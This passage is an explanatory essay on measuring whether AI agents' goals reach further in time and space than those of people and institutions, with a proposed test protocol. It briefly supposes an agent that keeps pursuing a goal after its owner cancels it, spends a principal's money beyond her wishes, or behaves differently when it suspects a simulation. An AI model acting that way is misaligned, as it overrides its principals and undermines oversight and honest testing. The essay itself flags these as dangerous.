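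Choices with larger stakes can show less discounting. In the early 1990s the United States paid people to leave its armed forces, offering them a choice of a lump sum or yearly payments that could run for decades. The lump sum equalled about six of the yearly payments. Someone with a *k* of 0.013 would have valued even forty yearly payments at less than two paid immediately, and so would have taken the lump sum. John Warner and Saul Pleeter (2001) studied more than 60,000 of these choices and found that over 90% of enlisted personnel took the lump sum, but only about half of the officers did. The two offers were worth the same at a discount rate of roughly 18% a year, so the officers who chose yearly payments presumably discounted by less than that, which means that a payment four years away kept at least half its value for them.

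As with AI agents, doubt about a later reward can look like impatience. Some of those who took the cash may have distrusted the government's promise or had debts to pay. Money is also only one kind of outcome. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* found that people gave less to a charity that helps in the future than to one of the same type that helps now.

### Keeping an intention for days

The human study closest to the retention test involved the same 250 people. Rummel and colleagues had them list what they intended to do on each of the next five days, and later asked which intentions they had fulfilled. Each extra day of delay cut the odds of success by about 15%. At that rate, someone who completes 80% of the things due on the first day would complete about 68% of those due on the fifth.

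People had 2.4 times the odds of carrying out an intention if they had put it in a calendar or on a sticky note. This doesn't prove that the notes helped, because people may write down the things they are most determined to do. Working-memory capacity made no detectable difference to the odds.

These results can't be fairly compared with the models' 50% success rate on *PM-Bench* errands that ran from one day to the next, because the people chose their own errands, reported their own successes, and received six messages a day that may have reminded them. A fair test would give a person and an AI the same instruction about container 31 and then leave both alone.

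### Projects that last for decades

Doctor and colleagues suggest that humans may be the only creatures whose goals can extend beyond their own lifespan. Nobody has tested this experimentally, but there are historical cases of people pursuing such goals. Each case requires separating how long a person worked on the project from how far off its outcome was.

| Person | Project | Own years of work | Outcome, counted from the start | Area |
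|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashrath Manjhi, labourer in India | Cutting a road through a hill by hand | 22 | 22 years | About 110 metres |
| Ferdinand Cheval, French postman | Building a palace from stones he collected | 33 | 33 years | One garden |
| William Beal, American botanist | Finding out how long buried seeds survive | About 30 | 221 years | One campus |
| Benjamin Franklin | Leaving money for two cities to lend and invest | Under 1 | 200 years | Boston and Philadelphia |

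Manjhi and Cheval are the clearest examples of persistence. They worked almost alone, and each could see every day how much work remained. Their goals reached far in time but covered very little space, like those of the cells that maintain a body.

Beal buried twenty bottles of seeds in 1879 and dug them up at intervals. He passed the experiment on when he retired, and his successors dug up the sixteenth bottle in 2021. The last is due in 2100. Franklin added his gift to his will ten months before he died in 1790. The money was to be lent to young tradesmen and grow for two centuries, and by 1990 the two funds held a total of about $6.5 million. His outcome was nearly as distant as Beal's, but he made no corrections along the way. Other people had to change the plan after his death, when few young tradesmen wanted the loans.

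People who work daily for decades towards one result are rare enough that newspapers write about them. It is hard to say how rare, because nobody keeps a register and those who fail leave little trace. Distant aims that take little work are common. Millions of people write a will, for example, which may take an afternoon and concern events forty years away.

### One person with and without tools

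A person's reach in space can come almost entirely from equipment. Without any, the exporter's operations manager can talk to the twenty or so people at the warehouse and walk about 15 km and back in a day. If the firm gives her the same email account, code repository and payment card as its postage agent, she can affect the same 273 organisations within three links as the agent can.

Speed and having a body still make a difference. The agent can write thirty emails in a minute, which might take her all morning, but she can inspect a damaged container or visit a supplier in person. Ten staff could act for her in ten places at once and keep working on her goal while she slept.

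Her reach through other people depends on their willingness to help. Jeffrey Travers and Stanley Milgram (1969) asked 296 Americans to get a document to a stranger, a stockbroker near Boston, by passing it only between people who knew each other. Sixty-four documents arrived, after an average of 5.2 intermediaries, or about six links. Nearly four in five attempts failed, yet an access audit that counted everyone within six links would have put almost anyone in the country within each sender's reach.

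### How long institutions last

Many human goals outlast the people who hold them because an institution takes them over. It helps to distinguish how long the institution exists, how far ahead it plans and how long it keeps the same goal, since these lengths of time can differ by a factor of a thousand.

The best data on how long institutions last come from companies. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 25,000 firms on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. A firm's chance of disappearing in a given year hardly depended on its age. Half the firms were gone after about ten years, whatever their industry.

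If the risk is constant and the half-life is *h* years, the share of firms that survive for *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*h*). With a half-life of ten years, the share that survive a century is 2^−10, or about one in a thousand. This figure is very sensitive to the half-life and to whether the risk stays constant.

| Assumption | Firms that last a century |
|---|---|
| 10% risk a year, the rounded rate Daepp and colleagues use for very old firms | 1 in 22,000 |
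| Half-life of 10 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Half-life of 11.9 years, their highest estimate | 1 in 330 |
| Their fitted curve with a half-life of 10.5 years, taken literally | 1 in 13 |

The last row is different because the fitted curve levels off. It leaves 7.5% of firms alive forever, to allow for those still trading when the data ended. Daepp and colleagues say that more firms may live extremely long than a constant risk implies, but they don't present the 7.5% as a forecast. The records cover only sixty years, so they can't show what happens after a hundred. The risk also changes between periods. *On the Mortality of Companies*, a separate paper with a similar title, shows that start-ups from 1947 to 1954 disappeared faster than those founded since 1994.

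A firm's work often continues after its "death" in these data. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for 8%. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company founded in AD 578, counts as having died in 2006, when another company bought its assets. "Birth" is the year a firm first reports sales in the database, so its earlier years as a private company don't count.

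### Planning ahead and keeping one goal

A long-lived institution can have short-term plans. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, and more than half said they would delay a new project to meet an earnings target, even at some cost to the firm's value. A company may publish a ten-year strategy and still make decisions mainly to improve this quarter's results. The published strategy is a stated preference, like the delivery agent's answer when asked what it is doing.

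Institutions can also outlast their goals. In 1938, Franklin Roosevelt founded a charity to fight polio, now called the March of Dimes. A vaccine arrived in 1955, and three years later the charity turned to birth defects. It has existed for more than 85 years but kept its original goal for about 20.

In 1983 the Finnish government set a timetable for disposing of nuclear waste, which was to choose a repository site by 2000 and start burying spent fuel around 2020. The second date slipped, but the goal has lasted for over forty years. Posiva, the company responsible, was founded twelve years after the goal was set. It has dug tunnels more than 400 metres down in the bedrock at Olkiluoto, and it plans to fill them over about a century and then seal them. The design has to keep the waste isolated for at least 100,000 years.

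Finland's repository for spent nuclear fuel is designed to last 100,000 years, probably the longest period for which any institution has designed something in detail. People will correct errors for only the first century or two. After that, copper canisters, clay and rock have to contain the waste unattended. The engineers chose this design because they could not count on any institution, including their own, to remain. Finland has pursued the goal for 43 years so far, and a report should give both this figure and the 100,000 years.

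Builders started Cologne Cathedral in 1248 and finished it in 1880, but that 632-year span is a misleading measure of how long one goal lasted. It is more accurate to credit the cathedral to two long efforts that shared a drawing. Work stopped around 1560 and resumed only in 1842. The later builders followed a medieval drawing of the west front, whose two halves had turned up in 1814 and 1816. For nearly three centuries the plan survived on parchment but nobody worked to carry it out, so by Levin's test there was no active goal in that period. The nineteenth-century builders also had reasons of their own, including German national pride.

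### Whether an institution has goals of its own

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that groups can have goals of their own, which would mean that Finland and the March of Dimes can have goals, as well as the people in them. They count a group as an agent if it forms views about the world, has aims, and acts on its views to achieve its aims. Their main argument is that a group's views can differ from its members' views. Suppose the exporter's three directors agree to buy electric lorries only if two conditions hold: the port is going to ban diesel, and electric lorries would then pay for themselves.

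| | Will the port ban diesel? | Would electric lorries then pay? | Buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board follows the majority on every question, it contradicts itself. A firm that has to act consistently needs a rule to prevent this, such as voting on the two reasons and accepting the conclusion that follows from them. Under that rule the firm buys the lorries, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that the members' positions on a question don't by themselves determine the firm's position on it.

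Critics don't think this shows that a group is a further agent, in addition to its members. Kirk Ludwig, in *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016), argues that statements about what a group does are statements about what its members do together. On this view, three people made the purchase by following a voting rule that they had accepted and could drop at any time. List and Pettit agree that nothing exists in the group beyond its members and how they organise themselves, but they and Ludwig disagree about whether the organised group should count as an agent too.

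An investigator can use a perturbation test to find out whether a plan belongs to a firm or to the person who proposed it. Suppose a director proposes a ten-year plan and then leaves. If her successors repair the plan when it runs into trouble, it belongs to the firm in the sense that matters for measurement. If the plan disappears when she leaves, it was her goal, and she was using the firm to pursue it. Changes of leadership provide such tests without the investigator having to intervene, but the results are hard to interpret because new leaders often arrive just when circumstances change as well.

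### Which human to compare with

The choice of human baseline can determine whether an AI agent is judged farsighted, even before it is tested. An agent that works towards an outcome three weeks away is looking further ahead than people do in most everyday thoughts, but much less far than Beal did.

Average people are a good baseline for deciding whether an agent needs closer supervision than the clerk it replaces, though the clerk herself, doing the same job with the same information, would be a better one. Showing that an AI exceeds what humans are capable of requires comparing it with the best humans, since many people exceed the average too.

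The best human examples come from a very large pool. If one adult in a million would keep at a project for thirty years, there are thousands of such people in the world, but a study of 1,000 adults would have only about a 0.1% chance of including one. Rare behavior in AI agents is likewise easier to find in a larger number of runs. Comparing the best of each group therefore tends to favor the group with the larger sample, as when 100 runs of an agent are compared with the most determined person in history. A fairer method is to test equal numbers of people and runs and compare the same percentile of each, such as the top 1%.

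Humans backed by institutions are the natural comparison for reach, because AI agents also depend on other people's servers, accounts and money. If the postage agent has access to the firm's repository, the manager should have access too. For persistence, an agent that a scheduler gives its instructions again every morning should be compared with a clerk whose office reminds her of hers. If the investigator counts successive models that share a memory file as one agent, the human comparison should be a post that several clerks have held, together with its files, rather than any one clerk.

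## Testing whether an AI's goals reach further than a human's

Even with a suitable human, the comparison can go wrong if it measures different things for the AI and the human. According to *Math for AI safety*, the longest AI time horizon was about sixteen hours in May 2026, while a headteacher may work on one school for thirty years. These figures don't show that her goals reach further, because the sixteen hours describe how hard a software task the AI can complete, while the thirty years are how long she has kept at a project. Her own time horizon on the same software tasks might be zero.

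### What a fair comparison needs

The test needs to score the AI and the human on the same quantity, such as goal scope or persistence, and to compare groups of similar size. One instance is comparable to one person, and a team of instances under an orchestrator is comparable to a team of people under a manager. Comparing one headteacher with 950 agents gives the agents a 950-to-one advantage in numbers. An organisation of about 950 people would be a fairer match.

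The human and the agent also need equal access to tools and information. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) points out that two systems can perform equally well with very different senses, options for action, timescales and memory, and proposes measuring these constraints as well as competence. If the headteacher learns of a flood abroad from the evening news while the agent has a live satellite feed, the agent may respond first only because of the feed. Both should get the same reports, accounts and budget, and be free to keep notes. Speed is harder to equalise because an agent may make a thousand decisions in the time a person makes ten, so the investigator should report results both per day and per decision.

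The standard of evidence also has to be the same for humans and AIs. Neither the headteacher's word nor a chatbot's is enough to show that they care about children not yet born. Both should therefore get the same perturbation tests, and whoever scores the responses shouldn't know which came from a person.

### Why several measures give only a partial order

Suppose such tests show that the headteacher has spent thirty years working towards a good school for every child within 5 km. A team of agents has 21 hours to close a security hole in servers up to 20,000 km away, about the maximum distance between two places on Earth. Thirty years is about 263,000 hours, so the headteacher's goal spans about 12,500 times as much time, while the agents' goal reaches 4,000 times as far in distance.

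| Rule for combining them | Headteacher | Agents | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time × distance | 1.3 million | 420,000 | Headteacher, by a factor of 3.1 |
| Time × distance² | 6.6 million | 8.4 billion | Agents, by a factor of about 1,280 |

Both rules are reasonable. Levin's diagram puts all of space on one axis, so an area on it is time multiplied by distance, but the area of ground that a goal covers grows with the square of the distance. If the rule is time × distanceᵃ, the agents score higher when 4,000ᵃ is greater than 12,500, that is, when *a* is above about 1.14, and the measurements don't determine *a*.

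Adding the two figures would be worse than multiplying them, because changing the units can reverse the ranking of the sums but not of the products. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) explains that a ratio scale, such as length, has a meaningful zero but an arbitrary unit. In years and kilometres, the headteacher's total is 35 and the agents' is about 20,000, but in hours and thousands of kilometres, hers is about 263,000 and theirs is 41.

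Without an agreed weighting, one cone can rank above another only if it at least matches it on every measure. This rule gives a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, including the headteacher and the agents. Adding measures makes unranked pairs more common. If the measures are unrelated and two agents never tie, one agent leads on both of two measures half the time, but on all of six measures only one time in 32. In practice the measures are partly related, so one agent would lead on all six more often than that.

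Hedden and Nebel are sympathetic to the view that an overall ranking always exists, even when it is hard to find. But they don't propose a weighting, and they doubt that one method suits every concept. An investigator can still choose weights for a particular purpose. A regulator worried about damage spreading across borders might give distance more weight, while a trustee choosing a manager for an endowment might care mostly about time. Each should publish the separate figures for distance and time so that readers can apply other weights.

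### Agentic profiles and goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe agents by a profile instead of a single score. They rate each agent from 0 to 5 on four scales, and give these ratings for four systems that are now old:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
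| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Only three of the six pairs of systems have a clear ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every scale, and Waymo's car is higher than AlphaGo on every scale. The car can't be ranked against either language model because it has more autonomy and efficacy but less generality.

These ratings would be hard to combine with hours and kilometres. Level 4 means more autonomy than level 3, but the scale doesn't define how much more, so we can't convert the difference into kilometres. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about this problem. It applies to rules that rank everything, put whatever scores higher on every measure first, and don't reverse a ranking because of a tiny change in the scores. Given a few other plausible conditions, any such rule applied to measures on different kinds of scale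 must ignore all but one kind. They think we can avoid this result by rejecting the theorem's strict assumption about how the type of scale limits the ranking.

Goal complexity differs from goal scope, although it looks more like scope than the other three scales do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a complex goal to a large maze with many choices and several things to do at once. They suggest measuring complexity by the number of subgoals, the length of the plan or the length of the shortest description of the goal, none of which includes how far away the outcome is. Waymo's car gets a 4 because it has to balance its route, obstacles, traffic rules and the passengers' comfort, but its trip may end across town twenty minutes later. William Beal's seed experiment, which spans 221 years, is so simple that it would probably get no more than a 2.

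*Cognition spaces* (2026) similarly separates computational complexity from agency on a map of natural and artificial minds, placing artificial systems high on the first but low on the second. An AI could therefore carry out far more complicated plans than any person, even if none of its goals extended past the end of the week.

### Reasons to expect larger goals than ours

Levin gives the most general argument. His scheme sets no upper limit on the size of a cognitive light cone, and he thinks evolution has enlarged cones before, sometimes in leaps when a new body structure appeared. He doubts that today's human range is the maximum. This is a good reason to think larger goals are possible, but it isn't evidence that any particular AI has them. Pezzulo and Levin add that cones can shrink, and that shrinking is sometimes the intelligent response to changed circumstances.

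Doctor and colleagues suggest that AI's goals could come to reach further than a human's through care for all beings. They argue that agents become more intelligent as they take on the needs of others, and that builders should aim for AI that can make the bodhisattva's commitment to everyone, everywhere. The standard used here counts only effort, so making the commitment isn't enough. But this objection doesn't apply to part of their argument.

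They compare the bodhisattva's vow with a vow to subjugate everyone in time and space for one's own pleasure. They regard the second as much narrower, even though both cover the same enormous range, because one person's wants are limited and fairly predictable, while helping everyone means finding out about an endless variety of needs and responding to each. So two goals that reach equally far in space and time can differ in how many separate things an agent must respond to.

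AI has a clear advantage in how many individuals it can attend to. Levin imagines a being directly concerned with the individual welfare of a "myriad of beings", which no person has time for. Someone who works 160 hours a month and gives each person ten minutes can attend to 960 people in that time. A million instances of a model could give ten minutes each to a million people at once.

An investigator could test this by sampling. Suppose an AI system runs a vaccination programme for a million children. The investigator picks 200 at random and changes one fact about each, such as an address or an allergy. If the system adjusts its plans for 180 of them, it is attending to roughly 900,000 children individually. A health minister who wants every child vaccinated would personally respond to almost none of these changes, though her goal covers the same country and the same years.

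The million instances must also work as one agent, for example by moving scarce doses to the children who need them most. Otherwise they are a million agents, each concerned with one child. Institutions can already do something similar, since a national tax office deals with millions of people individually. Attention to particulars is therefore a strong argument that an AI's goals can reach further than one person's, but a weaker argument that they can reach further than an institution's.

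### Why a vast goal may prove little

People already have goals about very distant events. Levin mentions people who are troubled by the Sun's ultimate fate and are working towards long-distance space travel. The Sun has about five billion years left, so an AI has little room to exceed these people by the content of its goals alone.

The best reply is to hold people to the same standard of effort. If astronomers discovered that the Sun would shine forever, space enthusiasts who carried on exactly as before would probably have been working for some other reason, such as wanting to see people on Mars in their own lifetimes. If most of them did carry on, the most distant outcomes that guide human effort would be much less than five billion years away, and an AI's goals could more easily reach further.

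The content of a goal is also a poor guide to its reach because stating a goal takes no effort, as with the bodhisattva vow. If a programmer added a line to a thermostat's code saying that its aim is the comfort of all beings until the end of time, the thermostat would still heat only one room.

A perturbation test would expose the thermostat immediately, so this objection rules out declarations as evidence, but it doesn't rule out large goals. The objection is more serious for more distant goals, because near and distant goals usually lead to the same actions. The investigator has to find a choice where they lead to different ones. For example, two canisters for nuclear waste might perform identically for 500 years, after which the cheaper one leaks. If an agent pays extra for the better canister from a budget it could have spent on something else, it seems to be responding to an outcome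 more than 500 years away.

The investigator should repeat the test without any safety rule that requires the better canister, because an agent that chooses it may only be following the rule. Even without the rule, many human engineers would choose the better canister too, so the test could show that an AI has a very distant goal, but not that its goal is more distant than a person's.

### Borrowed goals

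When the bicycle exporter gives its agent a ten-year target for freight emissions, the ten years may really belong to the exporter. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that AI systems can identify and pursue goals but depend on the human goals and values in their design. Pezzulo and Levin draw a related contrast. Living things have to set their own goals from the start in order to stay alive, while people supply AI systems with goals and data. (They also note that newer training methods are giving AI systems more autonomy.)

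But people borrow goals too. The botanists who dug up Beal's sixteenth bottle inherited the experiment from their predecessors, and few would deny that it was their goal. Popa is also mainly concerned with moral responsibility, and an agent might work towards a goal without being responsible for having it.

When measuring the size of an agent's goal, who keeps the work directed at the goal matters more than who thought of it. Suppose the exporter's managers lose interest in the ten-year emissions target. If the agent notices that a new shipping contract would make the company miss the target and finds a cleaner one, the ten years count toward the agent's goal scope. If it does nothing until a manager asks, the managers were supplying the ten-year goal and the agent was doing a series of short jobs.

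The exporter should test this by not mentioning the goal, rather than by cancelling it. An agent ought to drop a goal when its owner cancels it. If it kept pursuing the goal anyway, the goal would more clearly be its own, but the agent would also be dangerous, so a high score on this kind of independence isn't desirable.

The human example of agency in *Math for AI safety* is someone who chooses goals, revises them, and pursues them for up to decades. An AI could pursue a goal for just as long without choosing or revising it, so an investigator can report who chose the goal separately from how far it reaches.

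In *Extended human agency*, Noller takes the more radical view that AI is an extension of human agency. If that is right, there may be no separate AI to compare with the exporter's manager, only a manager who can reach further. Doctor and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI and the human it relies on to keep it running might be considered a single system. This view fits many of today's agents quite well, and we can test it by giving the same disturbances to the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. If the AI corrects no distant disturbances unless the person directs it, the extension view is right about that agent.

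### A test protocol

The test needs a job whose outcomes range from near to far and from soon to late. Suppose the exporter sets up a $1 million trust to supply bicycles to schools around the world. Forty people and forty runs of an AI agent each manage the trust for a month in the same simulation, with the same accounts, news and budget.

Half of each group is told to keep every school supplied for the next hundred years, and the other half is told only to use the money well. The first instruction tests how large a goal the participants can take up, which is what the cognitive light cone describes. The second tests how large a goal they adopt when nobody gives them one, which helps address the objection about borrowed goals.

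During the month, each participant reads reports of 25 future problems, one for every combination of five distances (1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 km) and five delays (a day, a month, a year, ten years and a hundred years). For example, a bridge on the way to a school might be due to close, or a supplier's patent might run out. Every problem would affect the same number of pupils and costs $500 to prevent now. Each report gives the same probability that the problem will happen, and participants say afterwards how much they believed it.

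A combination of distance and delay counts as within a group's goals if at least half the group prevents the problem without being asked. The investigator excludes any combination where most participants in separate control runs can't prevent the problem even when asked.

The investigator then compares all the combinations of distance and delay that each group's goals include. This is more informative than comparing only the greatest distance and the greatest delay, because an agent might deal with a problem 10,000 km away tomorrow and one next door in ten years, but ignore a problem that is both far away and far in the future. The AI's goals reach further than the people's only if they include every combination that the people's goals include and at least one more.

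A mixed result is quite likely. For example, the people might prevent problems within 10 km up to ten years ahead, but problems farther away only up to a month ahead. The AI might prevent problems at any distance up to a year ahead. This would mean that the AI's goals reach further in space for problems a year ahead, but the people's goals reach further in time for problems within 10 km.

With 25 combinations and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about one would appear to differ even if the two groups were the same. The investigator should therefore choose in advance the few combinations that will decide the result, and repeat the test with a different job. An AI that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently, so some of the problems should be real if possible. The result will also go out of date, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a case for reassessing agents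 regularly.

None of this measures persistence, since a participant could care about the next century for a month and then lose interest. Testing whether an agent keeps a goal for a given period takes that whole period, and language-model agents are so new that nobody could show before the 2050s that one had kept a goal for thirty years, as Beal did.

### Results that would count

What the AI has to do depends on whether the claim is that it exceeds a person, an aided person or an institution.

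| Claim | Human side of the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds a person | One person with the same accounts and information, but no staff or AI help | The AI's goals include every combination that the person's include, and at least one more |
| Exceeds an aided person | The same person with staff and AI assistants to direct | The same result against the aided person, with the AI working alone |
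| Exceeds an institution | An organisation with the same budget, whose staff change during the test | The same result against the organisation, and the AI's goals survive the replacement of its model and all its instances |

Testing forty people is enough to support a claim about typical people. To claim that an AI's goals reach further than those of the most farsighted 1% of people, the investigator would need to test at least several hundred people and the same number of AI runs.

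An AI can't easily exceed the capability reach of a person who can use that same AI. She can ask it to do whatever it could have done alone, so she should reach at least as far unless she directs it badly. An AI can more easily exceed her in goal scope, because she may know about a problem a hundred years away and decide to leave it. If the AI spends her money on that problem when she would not, it has a more distant goal than she does. Whether it should spend her money that way depends on what she told it to do.

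An institution is the hardest comparison because its goals can already outlast everyone who works for it. Replacing the AI's model and instances is equivalent to replacing the institution's staff. The new model should come from a different developer, since two models from the same developer may have learned the same goals in training. The investigator should also prevent the people who run the AI from restating the goal during the changeover. If the new model needs them to explain the goal, the goal survived because of those people, and the test has compared one institution with another instead of comparing an AI with an institution.
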